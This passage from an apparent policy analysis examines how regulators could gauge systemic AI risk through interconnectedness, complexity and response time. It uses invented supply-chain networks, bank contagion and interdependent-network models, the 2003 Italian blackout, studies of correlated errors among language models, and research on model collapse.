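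Finally, one system's output can become another's training data. Suppose a model puts a wrong dose on a health website. A rival company's next model may learn it from there, even though the two companies have no dealings. Shur-Ofry argues that false information could gain prominence with each round of training, and Kolt and colleagues note that developers still struggle to detect AI-written text and keep it out of their data. How much harm this does is unsettled. Training on AI-generated data sometimes makes models worse, but developers have also used it to build some of their best reasoning models.

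### Shur-Ofry's proposal and its later version

Shur-Ofry doubts that regulators can sort AI risk by area of use, and so proposed in 2024 that the AI Act's criteria for assessing risk include a system's level of interconnectedness. AI is now built into search engines, email and popular websites, which do not clearly belong to the Act's high-risk category, even though an error that starts there can spread to a hospital or a railway.

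The proposal concerns Article 7, which governs additions to the list of high-risk uses. It would not by itself change which general-purpose models have systemic-risk status under Article 51. But Shur-Ofry compares the few dominant models to hubs, which are network members with exceptionally many links. Hubs usually make a single network sturdier, because traffic can still flow through them when ordinary members fail. Early evidence suggests they may make networks more fragile when failures spread between interdependent networks. Shur-Ofry therefore gives some support to proposals to focus on the most powerful providers, even if their models are not high-risk.

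The argument for counting links has a gap as Shur-Ofry words it. The stated reason is that a well-connected system is more exposed to the failures of others, but that is a danger to the system itself. An app that combines forecasts from fifty weather services is very exposed, yet if nobody relies on the app, its failure harms nobody else. Systemic risk depends mainly on links in the other direction, through which a system's failure reaches those who rely on it. In a 2025 paper, Kolt and colleagues, including Shur-Ofry, fill this gap by saying that more interconnectedness makes it easier for risks to pass from an AI system to other systems. A usable measure has to record the direction of each link.

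Kolt and colleagues also use interconnectedness to decide when a regulator should act. In a highly connected system, the harm from waiting for better evidence can multiply as it spreads, whereas the burden of an early precaution, such as an extra safeguard, often grows only in proportion to its use. Strong links are therefore a reason to act on incomplete evidence. This argument depends on links spreading harm, and the research on banks below shows that they do not always do so. Neither paper gives a formula for interconnectedness, and Kolt and colleagues leave thresholds for particular settings to future research.

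### Four measures on one small network

An invented network is enough to show how the obvious measures differ. It has eleven members and ten links, each running from a supplier to a user:

- Model A supplies a greeting-card app, a menu translator and a tool that summarises patient records.
- Model B supplies only some ordering software.
- Two drug wholesalers use the ordering software.
- The larger wholesaler supplies hospitals 1 and 2 with 70% of all the drugs, and the smaller one supplies hospital 3 with the other 30%.
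- Hospital 1 also uses the records tool.

The simplest measure is the number of direct links. Model A has three and model B has one, so model A looks three times as connected.

A second measure is the share of paths that run through a member. Four paths lead from a model to a hospital. One starts at model A and goes through the records tool. The other three start at model B and go through the ordering software, so model B is on 75% of the paths and model A on 25%. Betweenness centrality, the standard version of this measure in network research, ignores the two ends of each path. It would give both models a score of zero on this network, so it is a bad choice for assessing a supplier at the start of a chain.

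Concentration measures how far users depend on one supplier. A common index squares each supplier's share and adds the results, so a single supplier scores 1 and two equal suppliers score 0.5. For the wholesalers, this gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. But both wholesalers use the same ordering software, so the score one step up the supply chain is 1. A regulator who asked hospitals only for the names of their drug suppliers would not learn that both wholesalers rely on the same software company.

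Ease of replacement depends on how the time needed to switch supplier compares with the time users can manage without one. Suppose the hospitals hold four days' stock. The software company can replace model B in two days, so an outage causes no shortage. The wholesalers need ten days to replace the ordering software, so the hospitals would go six days without drugs. If the larger wholesaler closes, the smaller one needs six days to take on its customers, who would go two days without drugs.

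| Member | Direct links | Share of model-to-hospital paths | Share of drug supply that depends on it | Days of shortage if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| Ordering software | 3 | 75% | 100% | 6 |
| Larger wholesaler | 3 | 50% | 70% | 2 |

The number of links is the least useful column, because it gives the same score to model A and the ordering software. The last two columns together are the best guide to what would happen if a member stopped working. They are also close to what the Financial Stability Board's case study looked at, which was criticality, concentration and substitutability. Path share adds information when an error travels far, but calculating it requires a map of the whole network, which probably nobody has.

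However, ease of replacement only describes what happens when a supplier visibly stops, so model B's score of zero is reassuring about outages but not about errors. If model B stays online and gives wrong answers, the two-day switch does not begin until somebody notices, and the ordering software may buy the wrong drugs for weeks.

Ranking the parts of this network by user count would be misleading, just as counting business users ranks florists above drug wholesalers. If the greeting-card app had two million users, model A would score far higher than the ordering software, which has two. A user count also wouldn't reflect a drop in concentration. If the smaller wholesaler moved to software built on an unrelated model, the ordering software would lose only one customer, but the concentration score at that level would fall from 1 to 0.58.

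### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models that fail on the same inputs behave as if they were linked, even if no contract or message connects them. Replacing model B with model A would end an outage, but it would fix a wrong unit of measurement only if model A gets the unit right. Financial institutions can be linked in a similar way. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) lists correlated portfolios and fire sales alongside defaults as ways one institution's troubles can harm another. A bank that has to sell assets quickly pushes down their price, which lowers the value of the same assets at other banks. The Financial Stability Board also lists market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers as separate AI vulnerabilities.

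In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and checked whether the two models had picked the same wrong answer.

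On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. There, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, and a regulator who went by company names would have counted them as independent suppliers.

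Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because exam writers choose wrong options that look tempting. Human candidates would therefore also agree on their mistakes more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how close a wrong answer is to the correct one. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes in total, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the proportion shared rises. The study still shows that using a different supplier is often much less of a safeguard than it appears.

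The same researchers simulated a job market to test the effects of this overlap. They had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure unfairness. Correlation can also help some applicants. In a version where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs did better by their own preferences when every firm used the same model, because those with offers had more of them to choose from.

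### Do groups of agents catch each other's errors?

Many companies now use several agents to check each other's work, which would be a good defence if the agents' errors were independent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested the idea with three agents, running on different models, that decided how bets on real events had turned out.

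The agents used GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. By a standard formula for averaging correlated errors, three such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The agents often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading. In those cases the evidence was a hidden link between them, and a fourth model reading the same pages would probably have added little.

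Agreement between agents can be misleading. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a study by McDonnell and colleagues of three agents that sorted cases by urgency. The agents made joint errors 3.53 times as often as independent agents would have. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the errors, so a hospital that sent only disputed cases to a doctor would have missed more than half of them.

Using a variety of tools does not solve the problem either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had different coding agents write the same software in Pascal, Python and Rust. They found 81 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures matched perfectly, and such matches were also common between programs from different agents. Variety did help to some extent, since many other pairs failed in different ways.

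Letting agents talk to each other adds links that could correct errors as well as spread them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs and finds that failures to correct a mistake or reach a sound decision were more common than isolated first errors. Both problems occurred in 78.6% of the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often discussion led to success after an early error.

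Most of these studies compare systems two at a time, which can hide how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. If model 1 misses questions 1 and 2, model 2 misses 1 and 3, and model 3 misses 1 and 4, then every pair shares one mistake and all three fail on question 1. Now let model 3 miss questions 2 and 3 instead. Every pair still shares one mistake, but the three models never all miss the same question. The pairwise figures are identical in the two cases, but the rate of total failure is 25% in the first and zero in the second.

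Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often every model fails on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key would look just like a shared failure. Even so, the result suggests that counting suppliers can overstate a customer's protection, because having 66 alternatives doesn't help with a problem that all 67 models get wrong.

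A regulator could test for hidden links between models without asking companies how they built them. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs. If two answers compressed together take up hardly more space than one, they share a lot of structure. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, the researchers found that models with less shared structure also made fewer of the same mistakes on all ten separate benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than groups of similar ability. This evidence is too weak to certify two models as independent, but it is better than knowing only that different companies made them.

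### When links absorb losses

Economists who study banks have long disagreed about whether more links make a system more dangerous. Some argued that a bank with many creditors is safer for the system, because each creditor bears only a small part of a loss. Others argued that more connections give trouble more ways to spread. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that both can be right, depending on the size of the loss.

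In a simple example, a firm fails and leaves a loss for its ten partners, each of which can absorb 15 before it fails too. If they share a loss of 100 equally, each bears 10 and all survive. If they share a loss of 200 equally, each bears 20 and all fail. The table compares this arrangement with two others of the same ten partners.

| Arrangement | Loss of 100 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten share the loss equally | None fail | Ten fail |
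| A chain, in which each passes on what it cannot absorb | Six fail | Ten fail |
| Two separate groups of five, with the loss shared in one group | Five fail | Five fail |

The switch happens at 150, the total that the ten partners can absorb. In the paper's model, the threshold is likewise the number of banks multiplied by the spare funds of each. Below it, the most stable network is the one in which every bank lends equally to every other, and the least stable is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to one other. Above it, the fully connected network becomes as fragile as the ring, and weakly connected groups are more stable than either.

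When partners are split into separate groups, more of a loss can fall on outsiders, who in the paper's model are creditors whom a bank must pay first, such as ordinary depositors. With a loss of 200, the five affected partners absorb 75 and outsiders bear the other 125. When all ten partners share the loss, outsiders bear only 50. Keeping groups apart therefore protects the rest of the system partly at the expense of people who depend on the firms that fail.

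The paper also distinguishes the number of links from their weight. If every bank's debts to other banks grow by the same factor, the system becomes more fragile however the banks are connected. Spreading the same amount of debt over more partners can make the system either more or less fragile. Heavier dependence is therefore a more reliable warning sign than a larger number of connections.

Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that popular centrality scores, which rate a bank highly if its neighbours also rate highly, can pick out the wrong banks when losses spread through debt. They propose "harmonic distance" instead. This is the average number of steps needed to reach a troubled bank from another bank, where each step moves from a bank to one of its debtors at random. The probability of moving to a given debtor equals that debtor's share of what the bank is owed. In a fully connected network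 of eleven banks, the distance is ten for every pair. If a group of banks has only 1% of its claims outside the group, it takes 100 steps on average to leave the group. After a large loss, the banks within a certain distance of the troubled one fail.

### From banks to AI, and to a threshold

Whether the result applies to AI depends on what passes along the links. A financial loss is divided, so a loss of 100 shared among ten partners is 10 each. But if a model gives the wrong unit to ten products, each product receives the whole error, and adding an eleventh doesn't make it smaller for the others. For errors in a shared model, more dependent products therefore mean more risk, unless the products have their own checks.

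Outages behave more like bank losses, because when a model goes offline, its customers can move to other providers. The numbers in the table could also be thousands of requests per second. Ten providers with spare capacity of 15 each can take on 100 between them. If they have to share 200, all ten are overloaded, and an outage at one company becomes an outage at eleven. Links to backup suppliers therefore protect customers only up to the limit of the backups' spare capacity.

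A threshold based on the number of links would mix up these cases. If the law gave extra duties to any firm with ten or more partners, then at a loss of 100 those duties would apply only to the one arrangement in the table in which nobody fails. It would be better to specify a failure and its size, then test how many dependent organisations could not absorb it or replace the supplier in time. The result could still lead to a fixed cut-off, such as a certain share of a country's drug supply, but the cut-off would apply to the expected damage.

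The test also has to state how many failures happen at once. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold falls in proportion to the number of simultaneous shocks. In the example, the partners can absorb a single loss of up to 150 but only 75 each from two simultaneous losses, so two losses of 100 at once bring down all ten, although one would be harmless. A regulator who assumed that two models would fail independently, when they share their mistakes, would set the limit for each loss twice as high as it should be.

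## Complexity: when small failures have large effects

In the example of ten partners who share a loss equally, a loss of 149 causes no further failures, but a loss of 151 causes all ten to fail, even though the links are the same. The complexity criterion concerns this kind of non-linear effect, where a slightly larger failure does far more harm.

### Complicated and complex systems

In a complex system, interactions between the parts change the outcome, so studying the parts separately is not enough to predict it. A system can have many parts without being complex. A mechanical watch has hundreds, but a watchmaker who understands each one can work out what will happen if a spring breaks. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) calls such systems complicated, meaning that people with enough information and expertise can take them apart, analyse them and predict what they will do.

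By this definition, the hospital's dosing tool behaves simply in its setting, because twice as many wrong doses would harm about twice as many patients. The wholesalers' ordering software belongs to a complex system, because hospitals react to its orders and it reacts to theirs. (Bank regulators use the word "complexity" in a different sense, as a later section explains.)

Paz treats AI systems in real-world use as complex in general, and argues that risk-based regulation fails because it assumes stable causes and proportionate effects. That may be a fair warning to legislators, but a criterion that every deployed system meets can't be used to classify them. A regulator needs to look for more specific patterns, and three of them cover most of what researchers mean by complexity.

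A threshold effect is a sharp change in outcome when some quantity passes a certain level. A clinic that can see 100 patients a day has no lasting queue if 99 arrive each day, but if 101 arrive each day, the queue keeps growing.

In a feedback loop, a process's output returns as input and strengthens or weakens the process. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Sellers use the predictions to set their prices, and those prices then become data for the next predictions.

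Darius and colleagues define emergence as behaviour of a whole system that comes from the interaction of its parts and cannot be deduced from any one of them. For example, traffic on a busy motorway can come to a standstill without an accident or a fault in any car, because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front.

Feedback loops can also create thresholds. Suppose the dosing error makes the wholesalers' software order 100 extra boxes of a drug, the hospitals' precautionary orders add another 50, and the next round adds 25. If each round is half the size of the one before, the total comes to 200 boxes. If each round is 90% of the one before, the total is 1,000, and at 95% it is 2,000. At 100%, the orders never stop. If purchasing managers were slightly more nervous, the same error could therefore cause a national shortage instead of a minor problem.

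### Two networks that depend on each other

The best-known mathematical model of sudden collapse comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. It has two networks with the same number of nodes, or members. One can stand for power stations and the other for the communication nodes that control them. Links within each network are random. Each power station depends on one communication node for control, and that node depends on the same station for electricity. A cascade then unfolds as follows:

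1. A random share of the power stations fails.
2. The communication nodes that depend on those stations fail too.
3. Each network may now be in pieces. Only the nodes in the largest connected piece keep working, and the rest fail.
4. Every node that fails takes down its partner in the other network, which may cut off more nodes. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until nothing else fails.

Let *k* be the average number of links per node within a network, *p* the share of nodes that survive the first step, and *S* the share still working at the end. In a single network, a surviving node works if at least one of its links leads to the large connected piece. With random links, the chance that none of them does is e^(−kS), so:

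S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

With two networks, a node and its partner must both be connected, which squares the bracket:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square makes the collapse sudden. When *S* is very small, the bracket is roughly *kS*, so a single network can keep a connected piece of any size, however small, as long as *pk* is greater than 1. The critical surviving share is therefore 1/k, and the connected piece shrinks smoothly to nothing as the surviving share falls to that value. With two networks, the right-hand side is roughly *pk²S²*, which is less than *S* when *S* is tiny. A small connected piece therefore cannot sustain itself, and the system keeps either a large one or none.

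Buldyrev and colleagues report that the critical surviving share for two networks is 2.4554/k. At the critical point, f = e^(−kS) must satisfy f = e^((f−1)/2f). The solution is about 0.28467, which makes 1/[2f(1 − f)] equal to 2.4554.

With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected piece until 75% of its nodes are gone, but two dependent networks collapse at 38.6%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes are still working. The table gives the solutions of the two equations for various initial failures.

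| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

These figures assume very large networks. In the researchers' simulations of 1,000 to 64,000 nodes, random variation made the threshold less sharp in the smaller networks. Near the threshold, a cascade can also seem to be ending. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in a review also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, describe a long plateau in which the working part barely shrinks from one stage to the next, followed by a sudden drop to zero.

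Weaker dependence can make the decline gradual again. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let some nodes work without a partner, as a server with its own emergency generator might. Suppose every node in network B depends on network A. If both networks have the same average number of links, B collapses suddenly only when more than about 21% of A's nodes also depend on B. Below that level, B declines gradually, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks.

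The layout of the networks also affects how they collapse. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that when the networks are square grids, in which nodes link only to their neighbours, any dependence between them makes the collapse sudden. A single grid breaks up when about 41% of its nodes fail, while two grids that depend fully on each other break up when about 17% fail.

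### What carries over to AI

The network model's most important assumption is that dependence runs both ways, but most dependence on AI runs one way. A pharmacy app needs its AI model, which works without the app. Parshani and colleagues' result implies that one-way dependence between random networks should produce a gradual decline. Mutual dependence is possible, however. Kolt and colleagues imagine AI that controls the water supply for cooling the data centres it runs on.

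The other assumptions fit AI no better. The network model assumes that each node has exactly one partner and no substitute, and that nobody repairs anything during the cascade. It also assumes that a node must belong to the largest connected piece to work. This makes some sense for a power station, but a pharmacy app does not need to be connected to most other apps. The network model also treats every node as either working or failed, so it cannot represent the dosing error, which leaves the AI model online but giving wrong answers.

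Buldyrev and colleagues note that their method extends to one-way dependence and to nodes with several suppliers, so some of these gaps could be closed. Even then, 39% would not be an estimate for any real AI system. A regulator can usefully check whether the systems that depend on an AI service also supply something it needs to keep running, because the model predicts a sudden collapse when dependence runs both ways.

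### The Italian blackout of 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. In their account, power station shutdowns disabled communication nodes, which caused more power stations to fail. The official *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, describes a different chain of events.

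At 03:01, a heavily loaded power line in Switzerland sagged too close to a tree, and an electrical discharge disconnected it. Other lines took over its load, and a second Swiss line rose to about 110% of its normal capacity. It could carry that load for around 15 minutes, but the operators were unaware of the limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss control centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to cut its imports by 300 megawatts. The reduction took another ten minutes and was not enough. At 03:25 the second line also failed because of a tree. Italy's other connections to the European grid disconnected within about 12 seconds, and its own grid collapsed two and a half minutes later. The last customers waited more than 18 hours for their power to return.

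UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout: operators could not reconnect the first line, they responded too slowly and too weakly to the overload, the Italian grid became unstable, and trees grew near the lines. It does not list a failure of the communication network. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) says that communication failures reportedly slowed the restoration of power, which made the blackout longer but did not make it spread.

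The blackout is therefore poor evidence for the mechanism in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, but a good example of a non-linear effect. The grid kept running for 24 minutes after losing one line, but the loss of a second shut down nearly a whole country. This happened because electricity reroutes when a line fails, which can overload equipment hundreds of miles away. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found a common pattern in the blackouts it analysed, in which a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other problems, such as equipment being out of service, to paralyse whole regions.

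Korkali and colleagues also tested the conclusion about dependence in a more realistic simulation, which joined a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network that let a control centre cut demand during a cascade. In the most pessimistic version, generators and customers at a site lost power as soon as the local communication node failed, and more connections between the networks could make the grid more fragile. In the other two versions, a communication failure only stopped the control centre from monitoring and adjusting that site, and more connections made the grid steadily more robust, even when power cuts could disable some communication nodes.

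For AI, this means a regulator should look at what a connection does before counting it as a source of complexity. A link that lets a provider monitor a product and switch off a faulty feature resembles the control links in the Polish simulation. If each extra link raised a system's score, providers would have a reason to remove the links that help contain a failure.

### Training on the output of earlier models

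The most studied feedback loop in AI occurs when developers train models on text or images that earlier models produced. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline "model collapse". At first, models lose information about rare cases. Later, their output may differ greatly from the original data and often becomes much less varied.

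Rare cases disappear partly through chance in sampling. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a particular drug interaction, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. There is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions it. A model that learns only from those documents cannot recover the fact, and neither can its successors.

The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original data, performance fell, and the models began to produce text that the first one never would have. By the fifth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into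 more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers do not usually throw away their old data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their set-up, in which each model trains on the original real data plus everything that earlier models generated. If every generation adds as much data as the original set contained, real data falls to a tenth of the total after nine generations but never disappears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that keeping the old data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it.

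Researchers disagreed partly because they defined model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because any increase in error met their definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse in the same graph, because the error did not keep growing.

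Later papers have found limits to both positions:

- *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping old data can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models collapse badly even so.
- *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that old data only delays the problem, and that developers may need to add fresh real data each time.
- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable, in a simplified setting, when synthetic data completely replaces real data. The minimum expected error at first grows with the square of the number of generations, so twice as many generations mean four times the error. Keeping even 1% real data changes this picture.
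- *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

The last two results are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. In the first, a little real data keeps errors from building up over generations. In the second, a little synthetic data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, especially the deletion of all real data after each generation. This seems right, since models trained partly on synthetic data have continued to improve. They also accept that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. That finding is more relevant to a regulator, because a model's average score could stay level while it stops identifying the unusual drug interactions for which a hospital most needs it.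 Detecting this feedback loop would require repeating tests on rare cases with each new version of a model.

### Agents that react to each other

Evidence about groups of AI agents is less developed. Darius and colleagues say research on systemic risks from interacting AI is only beginning, and they themselves offer constructed scenarios. Besides the electricity traders that herd, they consider agents that keep energy prices high without agreeing to, and markets that become chaotic because different kinds of agent interact. These scenarios show how a failure could happen, but not how likely it is.

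Testing agents separately may reveal very little about how they behave together. Suppose 100 trading agents hold the same asset, in an example adapted from one about riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. One agent sells at any bad news, another sells once one agent has sold, another once two have, and so on up to an agent that waits for 99. After any bad news, all 100 sell. But if the agent that waited for one sale waits for two instead, the first agent sells, no other agent follows, and the price hardly moves.

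The two groups are almost identical. Their average caution differs by a hundredth of a sale, and an evaluator who tested every agent alone would find that 99 of them behave the same in both groups. The outcome depends on whether the agents' levels of caution form an unbroken sequence from the most nervous to the calmest. An update to one widely used agent could create or break that sequence without changing the agent's capability.

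Real agents are less predictable than the ones in this example, and exchanges can halt trading. The example also assumes that each agent sees every sale. It shows that a tiny change in a group can cause a large jump, but somebody would have to run the actual agents together to find out whether this happens in practice.

### When a jump comes from the measure

Some apparent jumps result from how researchers measure performance. The longest-running argument about this in AI concerns "emergent abilities", a term Wei and colleagues used in 2022 for abilities that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. If such abilities really appear without warning, a provider could release a model only slightly larger than its last and find that it has a dangerous new skill.

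Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. With each step independent, the score changes like this:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves much more between 50% and 80% than between 90% and 99%, but its score on the whole task stays low over the first range and rises sharply over the second. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might think the ability had appeared suddenly, though they could have anticipated it from the left-hand column.

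This argument explains many jumps after the fact, but it has not made specific abilities easy to forecast. According to Kolt and colleagues' 2025 summary, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but the particular tasks it will be able to do remain highly unpredictable. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years, but OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of them, when earlier models had solved 2%. These scores show that forecasts can be badly wrong, but they cannot settle whether the underlying skill jumped, because a problem counts only if the final answer is right.

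The same objection applies to research on networks. Korkali and colleagues report the chance that more than half of a network's nodes remain connected. On that measure, even the single network in the table above would appear to collapse suddenly. Its connected share falls below 50% when about 42% of the nodes are gone, so in a very large network the reported chance would drop from nearly 100% to nearly zero around that point, even though the connected share would fall smoothly. In the two-network collapse, the connected share itself drops suddenly, from 31% to zero.

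All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates jumps in skill, but a regulator can deal with much of this problem by measuring harm directly. Some harms are themselves all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station does not shut it down. In such cases an all-or-nothing score describes the danger and a score that counts completed steps gives early warning of it, so a regulator would want both. A jump that appears in a test score but in no measure of harm is weak evidence of complexity.

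### How a regulator could test for non-linear effects

A stress test could start with a copy of the wholesalers' ordering software and a month of past orders. Testers would put the wrong unit into 1% of the prescriptions, then 2%, 4% and 8%, and record the resulting shortage each time. If the shortage roughly doubles at every step, the effect is proportional over that range. If the shortage jumps from a few boxes to half the country's supply between 4% and 8%, the testers have found a threshold. They would need to test at least three error rates, because a straight line fits any two points.

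Stress tests cover only the failures that somebody thought to include. European grid operators already had a rule that the loss of any single element must not endanger the system, and UCTE found that the grid was meeting this rule just before the first line failed in 2003. Testing combinations of failures takes much more work, because a system with 100 parts has 100 possible single failures, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The grid's emergency plan also relied on operators taking the right steps in time, so a test of the equipment alone would have overstated the grid's safety.

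Simulations can cover far more combinations, and can include hospitals that hoard or traders that panic. Paz also recommends using them to try out new rules, and says they are valuable for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction. The work on power grids supports this caution, since Korkali and colleagues reversed a famous result by changing the assumption about what happens when a communication node fails. One reassuring simulation from a provider is therefore weak evidence. A regulator could ask for several, with different assumptions about how people and systems react, and give most weight to the conclusions that hold in all of them.

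Data from real use avoids these assumptions. If the number of users doubles, a proportionate effect would double the harm, so if the harm quadruples, something in the way users or systems interact is probably making it worse. But the extra harm could also appear because people report more problems once a product is well known, later users work in riskier settings, or the provider changed the model in the meantime.

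A smooth trend also gives little evidence of what happens outside the observed range. In the table for two dependent networks, the share of nodes still working falls from 84% to 56% as the initial failure grows from 10% to 30%. At an initial failure of 39%, no nodes survive, although a straight line through the earlier figures would predict about 43%. Records of small failures therefore cannot rule out a threshold that the system has not yet reached, though they can show non-linear effects that have already begun.

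Near misses can give some warning of such thresholds. The two Swiss lines that failed in 2003 had already suffered a double incident in September 2000. France, Switzerland and Italy then agreed a procedure for alerting each other by fax if the lines were in trouble, but the Swiss operator did not use it on the night of the blackout. The earlier incident had revealed a dangerous combination of failures that counting the grid's links would have missed. However, a single near miss can't show how often the combination will occur or whether operators will use the procedure agreed in response.

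For AI, near misses might include a wrong bulk order that a clerk happened to cancel, or a group of agents that began selling before a trading limit stopped them. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents may not cover either case, because neither caused harm. A regulator who wanted evidence of near misses would probably have to request it separately and protect the companies that report them from punishment.

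## Time sensitivity: how fast harm spreads compared with the response

In the Italian blackout, the overloaded Swiss line could safely carry its extra current for about 15 minutes, but the response took 20.

Time sensitivity can be written as the response time divided by the time the harm takes to grow. Response time runs from the first fault until the harm stops growing, so it includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. If existing harm causes further harm, the simplest measure of growth is how long the harm takes to double.

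Suppose the model's provider needs 12 hours to stop the dosing error: 8 to detect it, 1 to decide to withdraw the faulty feature and 3 to withdraw it from every product. If the number of wrong orders doubles every 2 hours, the ratio is 6, so the harm doubles six times before the response takes effect and grows 64-fold. If the number doubles every 2 days, the ratio is 0.25 and the harm grows by only about a fifth. The table shows what the provider would gain by speeding up different parts of its response.

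| Response | Growth if harm doubles every 2 hours | Growth if harm doubles every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, as above | 64 times | 1.19 times |
| 9 hours, with instant withdrawal | 23 times | 1.14 times |
| 4 hours, with instant detection | 4 times | 1.06 times |

Faster detection helps much more against fast-spreading harm than an off switch, which is the safeguard people usually think of first. Neither makes much difference when the harm is slow.

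Some harm does not double. If the closed hospital tool injures one patient an hour, a 12-hour response means 12 injuries and a 6-hour response means six. For such cases, and for harm that doubles only up to a point, a regulator could instead divide the response time by the time until the harm exceeds what people can absorb. This ratio has a natural threshold at 1, above which the response comes too late. Suppose the wholesalers can correct 320 wrong orders by hand, and the error starts with 10. If the wrong orders double every 2 hours, they reach 320 after 10 hours, so a 12-hour response gives a ratio of 1.2 and comes too late. If they double every 2 days, they reach 320 after 10 days, and the ratio is 0.05.

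Response time is much easier to measure than how fast harm grows. A provider can plant a known error in a test copy of its service and time how long the staff take to find and remove it. Small mistakes in estimating growth matter. For example, if the orders double every 3 hours instead of every 2, they grow 16-fold in 12 hours instead of 64-fold. Williams and Yampolskiy record delays only to the nearest order of magnitude, which seems about right here.

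### When waiting costs more than acting

If harm can grow 64-fold in half a day, a regulator who waits for complete evidence may receive it too late to act on it. Kolt and colleagues would let regulators act on incomplete evidence because delay can multiply the harm, while the downsides of early action often grow linearly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final results or a study of exactly how likely the harm is.

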